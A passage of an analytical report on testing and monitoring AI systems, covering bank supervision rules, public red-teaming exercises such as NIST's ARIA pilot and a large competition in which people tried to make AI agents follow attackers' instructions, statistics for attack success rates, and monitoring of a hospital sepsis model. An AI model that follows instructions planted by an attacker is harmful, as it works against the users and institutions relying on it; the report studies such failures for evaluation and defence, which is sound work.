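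The bank would also need cooperation from the company that runs the model, which may serve thousands of customers outside finance. DORA makes the bank responsible for getting its suppliers to take part. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, several banks can arrange a pooled test of that supplier instead. This seems sensible for AI, since many banks are likely to build on the same few models. But a pooled test of the model would not show what the Lisbon bank had allowed its own agent to do.

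### The American approach to models

American supervisors developed a method that is better at finding errors not caused by an attacker. In 2011 they issued guidance, usually cited as SR 11-7, on the models banks use to estimate, for example, a borrower's chance of defaulting. It called for independent validation by people who hadn't built the model, ongoing monitoring, and comparison of predictions with outcomes.

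For example, a model might predict that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If 450 do, the bank knows there is a problem, even without an attack. The bank could check parts of a customer-service agent's work the same way, by comparing the charges the agent quoted with those customers later paid.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and the comparison of model outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets banks use a model before validation when there is an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on its use until then.

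The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to show that it led to one of these problems.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning program that scores loan applications, but not a generative chatbot that explains rejections. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of generative AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*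 criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the problems themselves.

Excluding generative AI from the guidance has some logic. A bank can check the estimate from a model that predicts loan defaults against what happened a year later. A chatbot's explanation of a mortgage usually has no later event to compare it with, so guidance written for statistical estimates would fit it badly. But that is a better reason to adapt the guidance than to leave generative AI out entirely. A bank can already check a sample of the chatbot's answers against its own terms, however quickly the technology evolves.

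The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order, and lists customer service among the uses it covers. The OCC (2026) wants controls to depend on the possible consequences rather than on how advanced the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

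The OCC's AI supervisory framework includes testing and performance monitoring among its 16 components. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that it addresses prompt injection and excessive permissions. The article adds that an agent can send customers inaccurate information without any intrusion, so ordinary security monitoring may miss the error. However, the framework creates no new requirements. It gives examiners better questions to ask, but banks still decide how much testing is enough.

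In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that AI came up in every bank examination and that supervisors asked about "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, supervisors were asking how banks monitor and approve AI agents' actions and whether they can trace an agent's decisions, Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). These questions resemble what a monitoring rule would contain, but the banks' answers are private.

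### What the public can learn

The results of European attack tests are also largely confidential. A bank reports its findings to the authority, and testers may not disclose them without permission. This secrecy is understandable because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers.

Supervisors could publish combined results from attack tests without helping anyone attack a particular bank. DORA already requires European supervisors to report every year on major IT incidents, in anonymous and combined form, including their costs, but its testing rules contain no equivalent for attack tests. Supervisors could report the share of tests in which the testers reached all their flags, or the typical time before defenders noticed the testers.

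The public evidence is better for a different exercise, the ECB's cyber resilience stress test. It examined how 109 banks would keep operating and recover after a severe cyberattack, but no red team attacked their live systems. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that banks' cybersecurity spending rose by an average of 45% as a result, and by 81% among banks that had spent too little. The number of critical systems that were no longer supported fell by 41%.

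The ECB did not publish individual results or raise capital requirements, so confidential scrutiny can apparently change what banks do. Banks that received less scrutiny showed no significant change. More spending doesn't prove better security, although the financial damage from attacks also fell. These findings don't show what a 12-week live attack would add, or whether it would be worth the price.

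The EU standards give no price for a test, but they imply a minimum of roughly 44 person-weeks of labour: three testers working full time for 12 weeks (36 person-weeks) and two intelligence specialists working for four weeks (eight). This excludes the bank's own staff, the authority's test managers and the cost of repairing anything the testers find, which could easily exceed the cost of the test.

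### Expense, scarce testers and live risk

The Commission addresses the expense mainly by limiting the duty to institutions for which it is justified. Where banks in the same group share IT systems, authorities should also prefer a joint test if it saves money without weakening the result. This approach works well for small banks but helps less for a medium-sized bank that only just qualifies, which must meet the same 12-week minimum as a global bank.

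Suitable testers may also be hard to find, since all the selected institutions need experienced teams within the same three-year cycle. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the standards, provided it records how it will manage the extra risk. The authority can block the contract. This exception allows tests to go ahead, but a weaker team may find fewer flaws, which would make the bank's defences look stronger than they are. Testers who understand both payment systems and language models are presumably even harder to find.

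The most serious objection is the risk to live services, and the Commission concedes much of it. Its standards list unexpected crashes, damage to critical systems, and the loss or disclosure of data among the possible consequences. They require a risk assessment before the attack, forbid testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions, and let the head of the control team suspend the test. Testers must also remove any malicious software they installed. These precautions can't rule out an accident, but a test on a copy of the bank's systems would leave out the employees who open emails and the old connections that nobody remembered, both of which attackers often exploit.

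The three-year interval is harder to defend. In July 2026 the ECB warned the heads of all significant banks that AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed. It gave the banks until 31 October to submit action plans, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*. The letter concerns attackers who use AI rather than the banks' own agents, but it implies that a clean test result now goes out of date sooner. Authorities can order more frequent tests, but doing so for every bank would raise costs and worsen the shortage of testers. Smaller tests after major changes would probably be a better use of the same testers.

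This system gives supervisors unusually strong evidence. The authority takes part in every phase and sees the findings, which meets the fourth level's requirement of independent inspection, although there is no pass mark of the kind the third level expects. The public gets at most first-level evidence, which is a bank's statement that it complies. Even supervisors learn little about a customer-service agent's ordinary answers, because a bank can complete the procedure without counting how many customers its agent has misled.

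## Public red-teaming exercises and how coverage is measured

European banks hire a few professionals to attack their systems, and the findings go to a supervisor. A public red-teaming exercise recruits dozens or hundreds of volunteers, in the hope that a varied crowd will try things a developer's own staff wouldn't think of. In autumn 2024 the US government backed one exercise open to any adult in the country and another for staff of the military health system. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran both.

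### The exercise open to any adult

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose that public bodies help run such exercises, and they describe three trials. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, so they are partly judging their own project. They wanted to address the criticisms that developers' own red teams tend to lack diversity and rely on lists of harms the developers wrote, and that the popular lists are too general to fit a particular country or use.

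The first trial took place online in September and October 2024, as part of a NIST pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. They attacked three kinds of chatbot, each standing in for a more serious risk.

| Chatbot | What testers tried to make it do | Risk it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV guide | Reveal the plot beyond a set episode, or withhold details it was allowed to give | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
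| Meal planner | Recommend food that broke the user's dietary rules | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Travel planner | State false travel information with confidence | Convincing false content of any kind |

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) explains that NIST uses stand-ins for sensitive information so that it can reuse its tests for years without handling real personal data. Developers train their models to refuse questions about biological weapons but have little reason to train them to protect the ending of *Friends*, the series in NIST's prompts. How well a model keeps the plot secret may therefore be a poor measure of how well it guards dangerous information.

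NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, attacks by red-teamers, and field testing, in which people used the applications for a realistic task. The fixed list contained only 16 prompts across the three scenarios, and half of them were about a Fourth of July barbecue. Red-teamers reported in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Under the draft plan, trained assessors would decide which attacks had actually succeeded.

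Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Kennedy and colleagues mention three language models, and both counts could be right if several applications ran on the same model. NIST's full report on the pilot (2025) states that seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from all three kinds of testing. If all 457 people had completed all three scenarios, they alone would have produced 1,371 dialogues. Presumably many of them dropped out, or the annotators read only some of the dialogues.

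NIST turned the annotators' labels and the testers' questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples.

| Kind of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one covers a different application and task. Testers generally find more failures when they adapt to a system's answers than when they use a fixed set of prompts. The travel planner and the TV guide fit that pattern, but the meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because those prompts dealt directly with nut allergies and coeliac disease.

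The 30 highest scorers then formed the pool for a second trial, held in person on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Four companies submitted products, which included office software and a text-to-video generator. Two teams tried to cause harms in six categories and also judged whether NIST's generative AI profile was a useful guide for red-teamers.

The teams found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the results were never published, reportedly for political reasons. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team had written a report that had not been published. The participant hinted at the cause by noting that it was January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. Kennedy and colleagues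 describe how the event worked but give no figures for its results.

The third trial, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias across nine countries and languages. That filled a large gap in the American online exercise, which used only English.

The online exercise reaches the second of the four levels of evidence because NIST published the instructions, labels and scores. The tests came from outside the companies that built the applications, but the scores have no pass mark. The public evidence from the conference reaches only the first level.

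### Chatbots for military medicine

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office sponsored the other exercise. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health care analysts, compared three popular language models in two possible uses, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). One was a chatbot that gives medical advice, and the other was summarising clinical notes, which VA clinicians later did with VA GPT without any required testing.

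A spokesperson described the exercise's design in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The department announced it within the military health system, and interested staff volunteered. They invented patients and acted out realistic tasks, such as asking for clinical advice. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody would favour a familiar product.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic bias. That is about four findings per person. The department's announcements don't include the number of attempts, the rule for what counted as a finding, or the results for each model. 800 findings would be alarming if the volunteers made 1,000 attempts, but would mean the models did fairly well if they made 100,000. The department also hasn't said how many of the findings it confirmed.

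Hiding the models' names during the test was sensible, but the department kept them hidden afterwards. A military hospital that already uses one of the three can't tell whether most of the findings concern its own model.

The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and to write a playbook for other offices to run similar exercises. It also promised to follow the risk practices in OMB's M-24-10 if either use went live and fell under that memorandum, according to the release in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. OMB replaced M-24-10 three months later. The public evidence here is at the first level, although the department must have records that would support a higher one.

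| | NIST's online exercise | Military medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Harms reached | Spoilers, unsuitable meals, false travel information | Errors and bias in note summaries and medical advice |
| Harms left out | The serious risks behind the stand-ins | Anything outside the two uses |
| People reached | Adult US residents who chose to enrol | Volunteers from the military health system |
| People left out | Children, people abroad, people who would never sign up | Patients as a group |
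| Conditions reached | Text conversations in English, one session at a time | Fictional cases |
| Conditions left out | Other languages, images, speech, use over several weeks | Real records, the time pressure of a clinic |

### A grid for a benefits chatbot

Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, meaning a view of everything that could go wrong with a system. Nobody can list every possible failure, but an organisation can list the harms, users and conditions it cares about, combine them in a grid, and count how many combinations the testers tried.

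Suppose a county benefits office has a chatbot that answers questions about food and housing aid. The office worries about three harms: wrong advice on eligibility, disclosure of someone else's data, and unauthorised changes to a claim. The chatbot's users are claimants, relatives acting for a claimant, and caseworkers, who write in English or Spanish. The chatbot has two tools, one that looks up case records and one that reads uploaded documents. Combining each harm, user group, language and tool gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells.

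The office hires testers, who make 1,000 attempts. The table shows where the attempts went.

| Harm and user | English, records | English, uploads | Spanish, records | Spanish, uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, claimant | 180 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong advice, relative | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong advice, caseworker | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data disclosure, claimant | 220 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Data disclosure, relative | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
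| Data disclosure, caseworker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised change, claimant | 110 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised change, relative | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised change, caseworker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 36 cells, 23 are empty, so coverage is 13 out of 36, or 36%. Reporting only the 1,000 attempts would leave out that nobody tried a Spanish document or checked whether a caseworker could see files she wasn't allowed to see.

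Even 36% overstates coverage, because it counts a cell as covered after 20 attempts. If all 20 failed, the true success rate in that cell could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failed attempts with no successes, and only six cells have that many. Testing every cell 59 times would take 2,124 attempts, about twice what the office paid for.

The cells also differ in importance. If a third of claimants write in Spanish, the office should probably move some of the 220 English attempts on data disclosure to Spanish. If caseworkers rarely use the chatbot, their empty cells matter less, although a caseworker's login may give access to more files.

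The office could also inflate its coverage by deleting the Spanish columns. That would leave 18 cells, 11 of them with attempts, and raise coverage to 61% without any new tests. Someone other than the testers therefore has to choose the rows and columns, preferably before testing begins. No grid covers a harm that nobody thought of, so testers still need to make some attempts that aren't assigned to a cell.

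### What an attack success rate depends on

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a success, how many attempts the testers had, and where their prompts came from.

In NIST's ARIA pilot, a chatbot violated its guardrails if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. This is a good definition for a benefits chatbot too, because if only leaks counted, a useless chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score.

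Assessors then have to apply the definition, and they often can't decide. NIST's annotators answered the question about guardrail violations 964 times, and some dialogues had more than one annotator. They recorded 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 cases in which they couldn't tell. In the other 223, they had nothing to decide because of their answer to an earlier question. The violation rate is 19% of all answers but 29% of the definite ones. A separate set of labels that NIST calls "calibrated" has 49 violations and 218 non-violations, a violation rate of 18%. These labels mix red-teaming with other kinds of testing, so none of the three rates is an attack success rate, but an attack success rate would also depend on the choice of denominator.

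The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose 50 people each attack the benefits chatbot 20 times, and 15 of them succeed a total of 20 times. The success rate is 2% per attempt and 30% per tester. Both figures are correct, but a vendor has an incentive to advertise the lower one.

In a much larger competition, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to get AI agents to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the attempts, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that all 13 models failed at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, which would give a weakness that worked once in 10,000 attempts about an 85% chance of turning up. It would be surprising if any model had never failed, so the more useful finding is that the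 number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

The source of the prompts can change the error rate more than anything else. In the medical red-teaming event that Chang and colleagues described in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate and hallucinations made up 51.3% of those, according to the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. So roughly one response in ten contained a hallucination. The study that the VA's inspectors cited found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in clinical text. The two figures are compatible because Chang's participants were trying to cause errors and the studies probably counted different units. Quoting either figure alone could give a misleading impression of how safe medical AI is.

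### Four calculations

#### A clean result

Suppose all 1,000 attempts on the benefits chatbot fail. As with the hiring tool earlier, the true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

If no attempt succeeds during a test, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate. For 1,000 attempts, that bound is 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, so a system that passes the test could still be breached in its first year.

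The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, that the chatbot doesn't change, and that the assessors notice every success. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Real attackers look for whatever the testers missed, which breaks the second assumption. For example, the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to an attack through an uploaded Spanish document, because nobody tested that cell.

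#### Many versions of the same attack

Testers rarely invent 1,000 separate attacks. More often they write, say, 20 scenarios and reword each one 50 times. If the chatbot resists one version, it will probably resist the others, so the later versions add less information. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with a "design effect", which depends on the number of variants per scenario and on how strongly their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2:

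1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8, and 1,000 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 93

The 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 93 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%. Adding more rewordings hardly helps, since with 500 versions of each scenario, the office would run 10,000 attempts and get as much information as from 99 independent ones. If it instead used 100 scenarios with ten versions of each, the original 1,000 attempts would be equivalent to 357 independent ones, and the bound would be about 0.8%.

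This correction is approximate because it assumes that the correlation is the same in every scenario and that the 20 scenarios are a random sample of those that matter. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so the 0.2 has to come from earlier tests or from judgement. CAISI also reports families of attacks that often worked on several models and in several scenarios, which suggests that the scenarios aren't independent of each other. If so, the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to fewer than 93 independent ones.

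#### Persistence

Repeated attempts add up, as in the earlier cyberattack example. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than that. The figure can also be too high. Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a method that always works and the other 99 never succeed. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but an attacker picked at random who tries 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting in.

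The benefits office could cut the odds from 63% to about 10% by locking an account after ten failed attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account. After a first success, the 1% figure no longer applies, because the attacker will repeat what worked and may share it.

#### Attacks nobody has seen yet

Now suppose the testers succeed 400 times, and the office sorts the successes by type. Twenty-four of them belong to a type that appeared only once. The Good-Turing method, which comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next success will be of a type nobody has seen:

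24 ÷ 400 = 6%

A collection with many findings that appear only once is probably far from complete. If the same testers continued, about three of their next 50 successes would be new.

The estimate assumes that the next success comes from the same mix of testers attacking the same system, and that the office sorts successes into types consistently. Broader categories would produce fewer one-offs and a more reassuring estimate. The estimate also ignores severity, and an unseen type could be the most severe. The first assumption fails once the office repairs the known flaws, because the old types stop working and nearly every later success is a new type.

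The same method could have made the conference's 139 findings much more informative, but the public count doesn't show whether testers found each one once or many times. If each was a separate type that appeared only once, the estimate would be 139 ÷ 139, or 100%, which would mean the testers had barely started. If they found the same 139 repeatedly, they had probably found most of what a team like theirs could find.

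### Can red-teaming measure risk?

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta treat red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole system, which should start before anyone builds it. Their red team might first ask whether the benefits office needs a chatbot at all. They object to collecting as many "gotcha" flags as possible, and they want ordinary testing and monitoring to accompany the red team. They consider red-teaming just a performance if it doesn't lead to repairs, so for them the value of the military's 800 findings would depend on what the department repaired. Some other specialists think red-teaming should only discover failures.

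NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A red team can show that a benefits chatbot will disclose someone's address, and perhaps how much harm would follow. It can't show how often this happens to claimants, because the testers were trying to cause it. Schwartz and colleagues make the same distinction, with red-teaming measuring how many violations testers can produce and under what conditions, and field testing measuring how often people come across harmful content in regular use.

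NIST includes red-teaming in a numerical risk score. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called a measurement tree. The raw answers are at the bottom, each level above summarises the one below, and the top is a single score. Anyone who doubts that score can trace it back to the answers. Greenberg and colleagues hope this openness will also make scores harder to game.

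The openness does help, because it lets readers see how fragile some of the scores are. NIST's TV guide looked riskier in field testing (4.29) than in red-teaming (3.55), which is odd, since the red-teamers were trying to make it fail. Annotators scored the red-team dialogues slightly worse, at 3.75 against 3.58 for field testing. The field testers' own impressions reversed the order, with a score of 5.00 that matches the median of five questionnaire items. The mean of those items is 3.33. Using it would lower the overall field-testing score to about 3.46, below the red-teaming score, so the order of the two results depends on the choice between median and mean.

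Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the outcome. They also say that until the method captures uncertainty, it is better suited to describing AI models than comparing them.

A measure is valid if it tracks what it claims to track, and people may disagree about what that is before anyone calculates an average. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, asks who gets to define problematic behaviour. The benefits office might define harm as a data leak, but a claimant might care more about being wrongly told that she doesn't qualify, which even an exact leak rate wouldn't measure.

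The CAISI competition gives the best reason to think that public red-teaming can measure how well models resist attacks. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This pattern would be hard to explain if the differences between models were due to luck. So when many people attack several models under the same rules, the results can be real evidence of which model is more robust.

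Red-teaming seems able to estimate how well one version of a system resists a particular group of testers making a particular number of attempts, which is narrower than measuring risk. A benefits office could use this estimate to choose between two products or check whether a repair worked. To learn how many claimants get wrong advice in an ordinary month, it would have to sample ordinary conversations.

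### What a report must disclose

A reader can judge the coverage of a red-teaming exercise only if the report states:

1. which version of the system the testers attacked, with which connected tools, and when
2. how the organisers recruited the testers, and how many took part rather than enrolled
3. what counted as a success, who decided, and how often the assessors disagreed or couldn't tell
4. how many attempts the testers made in total, and how many each person was allowed
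5. where the prompts came from, and how many separate scenarios they represent
6. the full grid, with attempts and successes in every cell, including the empty ones
7. how many types of success the testers found, and how many appeared only once
8. what the developer repaired, and what happened when testers tried again

A reader who supplies a correlation can use the first five items to interpret the success rate and redo the first three calculations. The seventh item and the total number of successes are enough to compute the Good-Turing estimate.

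Organisers reasonably object that a list of working attacks helps criminals. Chang and colleagues published their prompts and labels anyway, and pointed out that companies that sponsor such events don't have to release the results. Keeping the prompts private would be safer for a chatbot connected to benefit claims. An attacker could also use the grid's empty cells to find what nobody has tested, so the office might test those cells first or delay publishing the grid by a few months. Publishing the number of attempts raises neither concern, and the Defense Department could release that figure for its three models now without revealing any prompts.

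## A hospital sepsis alert and the limits of monitoring

Red-teaming can't show how often a system fails in ordinary use, so someone has to monitor it there. Many American hospitals have years of experience with this problem because they run software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning could be valuable. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100, and a score above a cutoff triggers an alert.

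The model is a statistical formula. It doesn't write text, and few people have a reason to attack it, so a red team would probably have had little to report.

### The 2021 study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

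The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. It sent no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, according to the website Patient Safety Solutions.

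| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 |

Staff therefore had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and often they already knew about that patient. The model flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases, counting patients as missed if clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time.

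The Michigan team defined sepsis using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, whereas Epic had used billing codes. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, the university's health policy institute, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called its definition imprecise. Epic, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*, responded that customers could find accuracy figures on its UserWeb site. A hospital could have read those figures before switching on the alert, but they wouldn't have shown how the model would perform on that hospital's patients.

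### Later studies and a second version

A second Michigan team tested whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors recognised it. When the team counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When it excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the figure fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, told Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, that data from after doctors suspect sepsis can make a model look strong without helping anyone in practice.

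The model's results also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

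Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first used the same fixed weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second trains on each hospital's data and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, with the old one working silently in the background. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each cutoff so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

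| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, and Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were realistic. But the cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cutoff.

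The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

Precision also depends on the unit counted. When each score was counted separately, only 2% to 4% of high scores at the same cutoffs were followed by sepsis within four hours. The same model could therefore pass or fail a rule that required "20% precision" without naming the unit.

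The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, more than four years after the first critical study began to circulate, Epic reported that over 100 organisations still used version 1.

### What a hospital would have had to measure

If the Michigan hospital had done only the simplest monitoring of version 1, checking that the software was running and counting its alerts, everything would have looked normal, because the model ran reliably and sent plenty of alerts.

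A review of the flagged patients would have shown that only 12% had sepsis. Many doctors would tolerate seven false alarms for each case they caught of a deadly illness. The worse problem was missed sepsis among the patients without alerts, whom nobody had a reason to review.

A modest random sample of the stays without an alert would have been enough to show that the model missed more sepsis cases than it caught. About 31,500 stays had no alert, and 5.4% of these involved sepsis. If doctors had read the records of 200 of these stays, chosen at random, they would have expected to find about 11 cases. Allowing for chance, 11 in 200 implies a true rate of roughly 3% to 10%. Even at 3%, the model would have missed about 950 cases, compared with the 843 it caught.

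The hospital would also have needed the time of each score and of the first antibiotic, blood culture or other sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Without those times, it could not have distinguished early warnings from scores that came after a clinician already suspected sepsis.

### Monitoring step by step

For the sepsis alert, a working monitoring process would have seven steps.

1. Log every score with its time, the model version, the inputs, and whether an alert reached anyone. The VA could not have taken this step for its chatbots, since nothing in a patient's record marked a note as AI-generated.
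2. Sample the patients to review, including some without alerts.
3. Obtain the true outcome. Ideally, a doctor reads each sampled record without seeing the model's score and decides whether the patient had sepsis, and when it began.
4. Compare the results with a baseline, such as the share of cases the model caught in its first three months.
5. Raise an alarm when the result falls below a limit that the hospital set in advance.
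6. Have a person find the cause. The model may have got worse, but a laboratory may also have changed its units, or the hospital may have opened a cancer ward.
7. Act on the finding by changing the cutoff, retraining the model or switching it off, and then measure again.

The third step is usually the hardest. It can take months to learn whether a reading of a radiology scan was right, and it may never be clear whether a chatbot's advice was. In their review of monitoring for NIST, Rao and colleagues list missing reference answers as a barrier, along with logs scattered across separate systems. Participants in their workshops also said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly. A hospital can easily settle that question by deciding beforehand who may switch the alert off.

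### When the alert changes the outcome data

Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records count a patient as having sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organ function worsens by a set amount at around the same time, and an alert can influence both. Suspected infection appears in the records as a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis. Its true precision is 20%. Now consider two ways in which the staff might respond:

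- Ten of the other 80 have failing kidneys for an unrelated reason. Because of the alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for them as a precaution. The records now show all the signs of sepsis, so the measured precision rises to 30%.
- Five of the 20 get antibiotics so early that their organs never worsen. They never meet the definition, so five of the model's best warnings count as false alarms, and the measured precision falls to 15%.

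If both happen, the measured figure is 25%, although the model is the same in every case. A hospital that retrained the model on such records would also train it to predict its own effects.

A patient who has sepsis but never receives cultures and antibiotics doesn't count as a case under the definition, so the model gets no penalty for missing her.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured in 2026, but they offer two reasons not to worry much. The sepsis rate at each site did not change significantly after the new version arrived, and the hospitals were replacing an existing alert rather than introducing alerts for the first time. These reasons help but are not conclusive, because the two distortions in the example push the sepsis rate in opposite directions and could partly cancel out, and the old alerts may already have affected the historical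 rate.

The cleanest remedy is to run a model silently, with nobody seeing its scores, and compare the scores with what happens to patients. The researchers would have liked to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. This is a good reason to do the silent test before launch. After launch, the hospital can have doctors review a sample of records to decide who had sepsis, instead of relying on treatment orders. It can also count only the scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. When the researchers did this in the 2026 study, the area under the curve for version 2 fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so version 2 probably does more than reflect what doctors already suspect.

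### How long a decline can go unnoticed

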